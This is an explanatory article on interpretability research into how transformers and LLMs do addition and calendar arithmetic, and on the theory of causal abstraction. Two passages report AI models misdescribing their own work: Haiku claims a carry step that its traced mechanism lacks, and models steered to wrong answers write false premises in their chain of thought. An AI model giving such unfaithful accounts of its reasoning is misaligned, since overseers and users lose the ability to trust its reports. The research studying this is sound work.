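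Ablations support the division of labour. On sums without carries, replacing the output of the Base Add head with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Removing all three heads at one position usually made only one digit of the answer wrong.

So the network treats the columns largely separately and detects carries, but it doesn't pass them along. It computes the carry into each answer digit from the two columns to that digit's right. This is enough for 45 + 55 = 100, but not for 445 + 555 = 1,000, as the table shows.

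| Answer digit | Sum of its column | Columns to its right | Carry found | Digit given | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | The units make a carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | The tens add up to 9 and the units make a carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 | The hundreds add up to 9, but the tens make no carry of their own | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The carry from the units has to pass through two nines to reach the thousands, which is one column further than the model can carry. A pupil who passes each carry to the next column can do this across any number of columns.

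The network's error rate fits this explanation. In a random sum, each column has a 45% chance of making a carry and a 10% chance of adding up to 9. With five columns, a chain of a carry and two nines can start in three places, so it occurs in 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35% of sums. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that a retrained version of the network got 12,621 of a million test sums wrong, or 1.26%. The paper describes the one-layer network slightly differently. It gives 0901 as the network's answer to 555 + 446, which implies that the network checks only one column to the right. Such a network would fail on about 17% of random sums, so the original account fits the error rate better.

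### Chains of nines

Quirke and colleagues overcame this failure by adding a second layer and training on extra sums with long chains of nines. They trained 15 two-layer networks to add numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Nine of these networks made no mistakes in a million test sums, five made between 1 and 10, and the worst made 199.

Quirke and colleagues propose an algorithm for these networks that allows a carry to be undecided. A column that adds up to 8 or less never makes a carry, and one that adds up to 10 or more always does. A column that adds up to 9 makes a carry only if it receives one. They label these cases 0, 1 and U, for uncertain. To combine two neighbouring columns, the algorithm keeps the left column's label unless it is U, in which case it takes the right column's label.

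In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens each add up to 9, so each is U, and together they are still U. The units add up to 13, which is a 1, so the whole chain becomes 1 and the network can write the leading 1 of 1,003. If the second number were 443, the units would add up to 8, the chain would become 0, and the answer would be 998. Engineers use the same idea in carry-lookahead adders, circuits that avoid waiting for a carry to move through every column. These adders match these networks more closely than the school method does.

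An automated search found every part the algorithm needs in each of the 27 networks that could add, or both add and subtract, with fewer than 10 errors per million. In one five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept only the 48 components they had identified, out of 152, and replaced the others with their averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random components. A harsher replacement reduced the figure to 62%.

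They also ran interchange interventions on four networks. Swapping only the carry that decides an answer digit changed only that digit, and control swaps that kept this carry the same left the digit unchanged. The third commitment predicts this result. There is no comparable result for the one-layer network.

The evidence for the rest of the algorithm is weaker. The proposed version settles every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign, but in the actual networks the settled carry appears two or three tokens later, just before the network writes the digit that depends on it. The three-way split into 0, 1 and U rests mostly on clusters in plots of the heads' outputs, while in the interventions each column's own carry is just yes or no. Quirke and colleagues also could not show that any single head picks out the column that determines the outcome of a chain of carries.

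These networks therefore keep separate columns and compute a real carry, but they don't work from right to left. The order in which they process the columns and the heads that do each task vary between networks without affecting accuracy.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Large language models are not trained specifically to add, and their method can look quite different. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that finds its last digit.

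| Stage | Size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inputs | One number is near 36 and the other is near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 |
| Combine them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Together, the two descriptions pick out 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The size estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer.

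This arrangement makes a carry unnecessary because Haiku's size path estimates the whole sum, including what the units contribute. In the school method, the tens give only 3 + 5 = 8, and the carry raises the 8 to 9.

The middle row of the table works like a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for this extra stage. A feature, the unit in which Lindsey and colleagues describe the model, switches on when the sum of its inputs is high enough. Suppose a feature received *f*(*x*) from one number and *g*(*y*) from the other, and switched on when the total was positive. If it responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then *f*(1) + *g*(4) and *f*(2) + *g*(3) would both be positive. These two totals add up to the same amount as *f*(1) + *g*(3) and *f*(2) + *g*(4), so at least one of those would be positive too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for "the sum is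 5" therefore needs an intermediate stage that recognises particular pairs.

The Anthropic team tested the two paths by suppressing groups of features, setting them to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9, but the team warned against reading much into this, because suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 this pattern would predict. Suppressing the size features of the inputs weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

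The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, when Haiku predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998, so the feature plays a similar role in a citation and in a sum.

### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues traced a replacement model rather than the original. They trained it to use 30 million features in place of the neurons in the MLP layers, because features are usually easier to interpret. The replacement is imperfect, so they added error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference on each prompt. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

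The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the interventions test it. The most informative interventions change the original model's answer, because some of the agreement between features results from how the researchers intervene. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism.

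Nikankin and colleagues found rule neurons in Llama without using a replacement model, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds evidence that such neurons, including ones for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, contribute to the model's answer. These findings make it less likely that such features are only a by-product of the replacement model, but they don't show that Haiku has no carry in the parts the graph leaves out.

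### Looking for a carry in other models

Researchers have looked for a carry more directly in models with public weights. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, represents column addition as a causal model with a variable for the carry, and tests this causal model with interchange interventions. The results for Llama suggest that the carry appears at the last token in the middle layers, but other experiments have found it hard to move a carry on its own.

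*Modular Arithmetic* experimented on groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one example, the researchers ran 347 + 231 but gave the units group its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of sums when made in the units group, 33% in the tens group and 68.5% in the hundreds group. The rates in the larger Llama 3 70B were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

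The researchers then took the units group's activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12, and put it into the model's computation of 347 + 231 = 578. If the units group also sent a carry, the answer should change to 582. If it controlled only the last digit, the answer should change to 572. The probability of 572 rose much more. This supports separate columns but not the idea that the units group sends the carry, so the model must handle carries somewhere else.

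Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched for that carry in Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read carries from the model's internal activity. Dalton then prepared pairs of problems in which swapping the carry should change only one digit. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap produced the predicted answer for 1.6% of 64 pairs in an early version of the model and 12.5% in the final version. Copying activity directly from one problem to the other did not work for any of another 64 pairs.

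These failures don't prove there is no carry, because Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places or the carry may be spread across many parts of the model. In the small networks, by contrast, swapping a carry changed the expected digit.

### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and, when it answered 95, asked how it got that. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before.

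Part of Haiku's explanation is close to the graph, in which the model combines a 6 and a 9 to get a result ending in 5. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1. The explanation gives a correct method for adding 36 and 59 but poorly describes the steps the researchers found.

The paper attributes the mismatch to two kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, in which people described the school method. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right, and nothing required its internal steps to match the explanations.

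The evidence comes from a single conversation, in which the researchers traced the answer but not the explanation. They showed that the account is inaccurate, but not how the model produced it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that an explanation given after an answer is a separate computation, which could use the internal state that led to the answer or construct a plausible story from the answer alone. Collecting more explanations can't settle this, because a model can also use a cause without mentioning it.

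### Steps written before the answer

When a model writes out its working before it answers, however, each word becomes part of the input for the next. A written "carry the 1" can therefore affect the result even if the model has no usable carry inside it.

Dalton tested this by preventing Olmo from attending to parts of its own working. Hiding only the step that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random step, but the carry was often still visible in the previous step, where the model had calculated it. When Dalton hid both steps, the final version of the model changed the relevant digit significantly more often than when Dalton hid a random pair. Hiding both also disturbed other digits, so the damage can't come from the missing carry alone.

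The quality of the working mattered too. Dalton gave each of three successive versions of Olmo the working produced by all three. Every version answered more accurately when given working from the final one, which had been trained with rewards for correct answers. The working therefore helped them, although they might have been checking it or copying a result instead of following the steps.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about multi-step arithmetic problems. The models they studied calculated the intermediate results while writing out the steps, and had not worked out the answer by the end of the problem. The written steps were therefore part of how the models reached the answer.

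The working a model writes before its answer is not always part of the calculation, though. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found tasks in which a probe could read a model's final answer before the model began to write. When the researchers pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes wrote false premises to support that answer, or reasoning that did not lead to it.

### What an explanation is evidence for

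*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions for a genuine report of an internal state. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes. The state must influence the report internally, rather than through text the model has already written, and the model must register the state before putting it into words. A model that describes itself as a transformer can be accurate and still fail the other conditions, because it may have learned that description in training.

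Haiku's account of the carry fails the first condition. Even its correct claim about 6 + 9 could have come from the question, without any access to the features that produced the answer. A better test would replace the 6 + 9 feature with the 9 + 9 feature while the model answers, then restore the original feature and ask for an explanation. If the explanation still began with 6 + 9, that would suggest the model was reconstructing the method from the question. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their internal processes accurately, which would require training on more than human explanations of arithmetic.

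People's explanations raise a similar problem. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and may explain those judgments using general beliefs about how people make such decisions. Ericsson and Simon distinguished reporting information from explaining a process. Someone adding in columns may reliably report that they are holding a 1 in mind, but be unable to explain how they recalled that 6 + 9 is 15.

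Haiku's answer is therefore good evidence that it can describe column addition, but very weak evidence that it used it to get 95. Written working is stronger evidence when it comes before the answer, but only if changing or hiding a step affects the result as it would in the taught method. In column addition, changing a carry should change the next digit.

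## Months, weekdays and hours in a language model

Finding the month six months after August is clock arithmetic with modulus 12, and finding the day three days after Friday is clock arithmetic with modulus 7. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions using ordinary addition. For the August question, it adds 6 and 8 with the same machinery it uses for other sums, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not add like a clock, although calendar questions seem the most likely case for clock arithmetic because the task is cyclic and language models arrange months and days in circles.

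### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles by splitting models' activity into features and grouping features that point in similar directions. They tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions right, and Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 10 and 8, about what guessing would give.

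To test whether the circles affect the answer, Engels and colleagues changed the vector at the word for the day or month in Llama and Mistral. In a prompt naming Monday, for example, they could set the circle's two coordinates to Thursday's position and replace the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for Thursday almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector with Thursday's did. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

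The experiment shows that the later layers can read the starting day from the circle, but not how they add two days to it. A model could turn Monday's position into the number 1, add 2 and look up the third day, and it would respond to the intervention in the same way. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer at the last token in Mistral's later layers. They suggested that the model might use the Clock or the Pizza to produce it, but did not test this.

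The circle of days also lacks the meaningful in-between positions of a clock face, where an hour hand halfway between 1 and 2 means half past one. Engels and colleagues saw hints of such positions in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but stating a time of day moved the vector by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far.

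Gupta and colleagues then moved the vector halfway to the next day on the circle and had the model predict the hour of an event. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. It changed by one to two hours when they instead moved the vector the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times. They concluded that the circle behaves like seven separate states. The days are spaced roughly equally around it, as the clock comparison requires, but the positions between them don't seem to represent anything.

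### Circles that nobody needs for adding

If GPT-2 can't answer the questions, it must have the circles for another reason. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace the circles to how often words occur together. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August.

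These frequencies, corrected for how common each month is, form a table with twelve rows and twelve columns. Moving every month along by one leaves the table unchanged. Any table with this symmetry breaks down into sine and cosine waves over the months. Neighbouring months occur together most often, so the strongest wave is the slowest one, which completes one cycle a year. Plotting its cosine against its sine places the months in order around a circle.

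Simple word embeddings, which record only which words occur together, should therefore contain the circle as well. Karkada and colleagues trained such embeddings on Wikipedia and found the circle. It remained even when they removed every sentence in which two months occur together, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain why embeddings of musical chords form the circle of fifths.

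A circle in a model's representation does not show that the model computes by moving around it. In the networks trained on modular addition, the circles came from that training, so it was reasonable to suspect that they had something to do with adding. But a language model would have a circle of months even if it never had to add a month to anything.

### Finding the part of a vector to swap

To learn how Llama adds, Feucht and colleagues had to interfere where it combines the month with the number. They used interchange interventions, which require knowing what to swap. This is hard to identify because each vector in Llama has 4,096 entries, and the information about the month may be spread over many of them.

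*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of two neurons. The network receives two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and should output "true" only if both are true. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20° and outputs "true" if the values of its two neurons add up to more than 1.8. The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs 0 and 1, and 0.60 and 1.28 for the inputs 1 and 1.

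Suppose we try to change the first input from 0 to 1 by swapping the first neuron's value. The neurons then hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". The swap fails because no single neuron holds the first input. If we undo the rotation before swapping, the two coordinates are exactly the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate then gives 1 and 1, and the network outputs "true".

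Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, finds suitable directions by training. It belongs to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a network. It works as follows for the starting month in a calendar question.

1. Choose a layer, a token and a small number of directions in the vector there.
2. Run two prompts, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October".
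3. In the first run, replace the part of the vector along those directions with the corresponding part from the second run. If **h** is the first vector, **h′** the second and **R** the matrix whose columns are the directions, the new vector is **h** + **RR**ᵀ(**h′** − **h**).
4. Adjust the directions to make the predicted answer more probable, while leaving the model's own weights alone. Here the prediction is December, which is two months after October.

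Feucht and colleagues measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives exactly the predicted answer. Training selects directions that produce those answers, so a high score on the training pairs would mean little. For each task, they trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and measured accuracy on 512 others. They drew all the pairs from prompts that Llama answers correctly.

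### Layer 18

The study covered questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, along with ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. Llama correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions when the number to add was at most one full cycle.

The model brings both inputs together at the last token of the prompt. The number to add arrives there at about layer 15, and the starting month, day or hour follows. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy before and after the MLP in layer 18.

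| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points just after the MLP. Before the MLP, researchers can therefore change the month without changing the number to add, but after it they can mostly change only the result. In ordinary sums, the two numbers are harder to separate even before the MLP.

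If Llama computed the answer by rotating around a circle of twelve months, that circle should be present at the last token when the inputs combine. Feucht and colleagues looked for it with the same type of probe as Engels and colleagues, and could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This alone is weak evidence against a circle at layer 18, because the probes searched only the five largest principal components. In Mistral, the circle for the answer did not appear in the largest components until Engels and colleagues subtracted everything that depended on only one input. Swaps between different tasks give a more direct test.

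### Swapping sums and calendar questions

A model that represents months only as positions on a twelve-month circle can't represent 3 and 15 differently, because both are March, whereas a model that adds ordinary numbers first must do so. The two accounts therefore predict different results when researchers copy the activity that holds the answer to a calendar question into the model's computation of an ordinary sum.

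| Question that supplies the activity | Answer to the question | Result in the sum if the model adds first | Result in the sum if it turns a dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months after January | March | 3 | 3 |
| Fourteen months after January | March | 15 | 3 |
| Six months after August | February | 14 | 2 |

Feucht and colleagues ran these swaps at layer 18, and the results matched the column for adding first. Llama gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. These answers may occur because calendar questions never involve sums in the hundreds, so the activity from a calendar question may not specify a hundreds digit. The swap never made the model more likely to name a month.

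Swaps in the other direction also worked. When the researchers put the activity from 6 + 8 into a month question, Llama tended to answer February. Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Since a layer can turn the 14 from an ordinary sum into February, it must be able to use ordinary numbers as input.

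The case is weakest for weekdays, because it is unclear which number Llama assigns to each day. Months have an obvious numbering, and hours are already numbers. The weekday swaps make sense only if Monday is 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and don't claim to understand it.

### Circles of period 2, 5 and 10

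At layer 18, the model represents the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which are also part of the number helix in two-digit addition. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the AI company Goodfire's summary of the study, gives the example of 6 + 8, for which the model gets 0 on the circle of period 2 and 4 on the circles of period 5 and 10. The clock comparison is therefore wrong about which circles the model uses, but it may still be right that the model adds angles.

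These short circles can't be the whole representation, because 4 (April) and 14 (February) have the same position on all three. Feucht and colleagues also found circles of period 20, 50 and 100.

To test whether the circles affect calendar answers, the researchers located the circles using only ordinary sums, then moved the activity in calendar questions to the positions for a different sum. For example, the sum for four months after March is 7, so moving the activity to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, these changes worked in all three calendar tasks, but only when the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Results also varied between prompts. The method worked for most target months when the prompt was about seven months after January, but largely failed when it was about three months after January.

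Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its summary for this reason. Such a strong push puts the model in a state it would never normally reach. The push shows that the circles can control the answer, but other activity probably helps determine it when nobody interferes. The swaps between tasks are better evidence because they use activity the model produced itself.

### The 28 neurons

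Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that do the adding. They selected those whose output lies largely along the directions that hold the answer to an ordinary sum, using a cutoff they chose by eye. This gave 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. Applying the same cutoff to the calendar tasks gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the hour neurons were among the original 28.

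The table gives Llama's accuracy when the researchers set different neurons in that layer to zero. The calendar rows cover questions that add at most one full cycle.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

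These few neurons account for most of the layer's contribution on all four tasks. But without them the model still does much better than guessing, especially on hours, so other layers must also contribute. The fall from 95% to 86% comes mostly from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that their cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods.

Each neuron writes to the circle for its own period. When the model is asked what time it is four hours after 18:00, each neuron of period 5 adds an arrow to the circle of period 5. Together the arrows point to 2, the remainder when 22 (18 + 4) is divided by 5. Two neurons handle odd and even sums. Removing only these makes the model's answers less certain, because some probability moves to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

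On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a signal that depends mainly on the starting hour by one that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, the first signal is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number to add is one more than a multiple of 5. The Clock requires products of this kind, which earlier work on two-digit addition could not isolate. However, Feucht and colleagues did not test whether the products combine as the Clock's trigonometric identities require. In ordinary sums, both signals in all 28 neurons depend on both numbers.

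### From 14 back to February

Nobody has explained how Llama turns 14 into February. The model has to subtract 12 or do something equivalent, and Feucht and colleagues leave this step for future work. Llama doesn't seem to use a general ability to find remainders, because it does poorly when a prompt explicitly asks for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24.

The circle for the answer appears after this step and affects the model's output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues averaged Llama's activity at layer 28 for each weekday answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. When they moved the activity along the curve, the probability shifted steadily from one day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

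The circle of weekdays at layer 28 describes how Llama arranges its possible answers. The model has combined the inputs ten layers earlier, so moving along the circle by hand, as in this experiment, doesn't reproduce how the model reached an answer.

### Errors at the end of the year

The two accounts also predict different mistakes. On a dial, counting four months from November takes the same turn as counting four months from January, so both should be equally easy. A model that adds first needs an extra step whenever the sum exceeds 12, so it should make more mistakes on those problems.

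Of the 144 questions that add between one and twelve months, Llama correctly answered all 66 with sums of 12 or less. It got 26 of the 78 questions that run past December wrong, or a third. Its accuracy with numbers of up to two full cycles was as follows.

| Task | Answer within the first cycle | Answer past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

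The swaps help locate these failures. For example, Llama gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. The sum is 30, which corresponds to June. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the activity from wrongly answered month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of the interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, so someone who assumed it used a dial would mistakenly look for the fault in the addition.

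This evidence comes from a single model, and the pattern of errors is not the same in every test. Engels and colleagues used a different prompt with the closely related Llama 3 8B, which made only one mistake on their 144 month questions, even though 78 of them also go past December. The wording of the question also affects Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell to 19% when Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

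Mistral's mistakes follow a different pattern. Of its 19 wrong answers to the month questions, 17 were exactly one month too early, and six came from questions where the answer falls in the same year as the starting month. A method that places months on a dial slightly imprecisely could produce near misses like these, and so could counting the starting month as the first, which makes April four months from January. No one has traced Mistral's addition as Feucht and colleagues traced Llama's, and the errors alone aren't enough to determine which method it uses.

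## Criteria for saying that a network implements an algorithm

Mistral's mistakes are consistent with more than one method, but swapping internal states in Llama distinguished between adding first and turning a dial. Causal abstraction, the theory behind such swaps, gives an exact condition for when an algorithm describes a network. Much of the argument over what a network "really" implements is about how strict that condition should be.

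### Two routes to the same answer

The condition applies to an algorithm written as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. A mapping translates the network's internal states into values of those variables, and changes to the network into changes to the variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two routes always agree. On one route, researchers change the network's state, let the network finish, and translate the result. On the other, they translate the change first and make it in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a formula that amounts to

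τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)),

where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the network, τ translates states and ω translates changes.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The algorithm, which a person might also use, computes an intermediate variable *S* = *x* + *y* and then outputs *S* + *z*. Suppose that one neuron's activity is always ten times *x* + *y*. The mapping from the network to the algorithm then divides that activity by ten to get *S*. To test whether the network implements the algorithm, we can run it on 1 + 2 + 3 but give the neuron the activity it has during 4 + 6 + 9.

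| Step | In the network | In the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 + 2 + 3 | The neuron is at 30 | *S* = 3 |
| Make the change | Set the neuron to 100 | Set *S* to 10 |
| Finish | The output should be 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

The 1,000 possible problems give a million pairs to test. If the two columns agree for every pair, the neuron has the same causal role in the network as *S* has in the algorithm.

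A single successful swap proves much less. In the 2021 paper's example, the first set of numbers is 1, 2 and 3 and the second is 4, 5 and 6, so the algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 after the swap. But a neuron that held *y* + *z* would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6), as would one that held *x* + *z* (4 + 6 + 2), because each number in the second set is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first. If the second set were 4, 6 and 9, the three predictions would be 13, 16 and 15. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares similar competing hypotheses in each layer of GPT-2 small, with separate candidates for a single number, a sum of two numbers and the complete sum.

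A network can also meet the condition without computing *x* + *y* as an intermediate step. Suppose it only copies *x* and *y* to some location and adds all three numbers in its last step. Replacing both copies with 4 and 6 still gives 13, and the mapping "add the two copies" satisfies the condition for every pair, but the addition happens in the mapping and not at that location in the network. Replacing one copy at a time reveals this. Changing only the copy of *x* to 4 gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which could not happen if only the sum remained. Feucht and colleagues relied on this kind of evidence when they located Llama's addition in layer 18.

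Constructive abstraction, the strictest version of the theory, requires each variable to have its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first allow a reversible change of coordinates, such as a rotation found by distributed alignment search. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this looser version as the definition of implementing an algorithm.

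Real networks seldom match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps that match. The 2021 study applied the method to a language task with a known correct algorithm, which requires reasoning about words like "every" and "no". A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of the problems right and partly matched the algorithm. An LSTM got 46% right and showed no such match.

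### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks for a particular new answer, whereas causal scrubbing makes every replacement that should leave the answer unchanged if the proposed algorithm is right. The method, described in Redwood Research's 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), starts from a diagram of the network, a smaller diagram of the proposed algorithm, and a list of which parts correspond.

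If a neuron holds *x* + *y*, the network should still answer 6 to 1 + 2 + 3 when the neuron's activity is replaced with its activity from any problem whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as 0 + 3 + 8. Any part of the network that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant should work just as well with its activity from a random problem. The procedure works backwards from the output, makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis permits, and compares the network's average performance with its normal performance. A large drop means the hypothesis has left out something the network needs.

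The replacement values always come from real inputs because the method tests whether a component carries relevant information, not whether the network can work without it. Setting a component to zero tests something else, since it can push later layers outside their usual range, and replacing it with its average removes variation that those layers may rely on.

Scrubbing checks whether a hypothesis sorts inputs into the right groups, and Redwood Research acknowledge that some wrong hypotheses will pass. A vague hypothesis, such as "the answer depends on all three numbers", passes easily because it permits hardly any replacements. Redwood Research therefore suggest starting with a broad claim and making it more specific while watching the score. Unlike a compact proof, a good score provides no guarantee, and a later hypothesis can overturn the result.

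### A mapping that does all the work

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the change of coordinates to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if it can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions, as long as the swaps use values that real inputs can produce.

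1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as strings of text do.
2. No two inputs lead to the same state in any layer, so a state always identifies its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The three-number sum shows roughly why these are enough. Suppose a network adds *y* and *z* first, but we want to show that it computes *x* + *y*. Each state identifies the whole problem, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can look up *x* + *y* for every state. When a swap should give the answer 13, some state produces 13, and the mapping can put the network in that state. The network then passes every test for computing *x* + *y*, even though it never computes that sum.

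The theorem guarantees only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible neural network as the mapping, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps. These models can't do the task, so the fifth assumption fails, and the ability must have come from training the mapping.

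In their other task, a network judges whether two pairs of objects are of the same kind, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. An untrained network matched the algorithm on more than 80% of swaps. But for an algorithm whose intermediate variable is a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% even in trained networks. The researchers attribute this to a mapping that was too small.

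### Many explanations of one network

The algorithm can be undetermined even when the network is small and the mapping is simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person can check this by testing for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for parts that compute XOR on their own.

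In one study, researchers found 85 circuits that each solve the task perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under every swap. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

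Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

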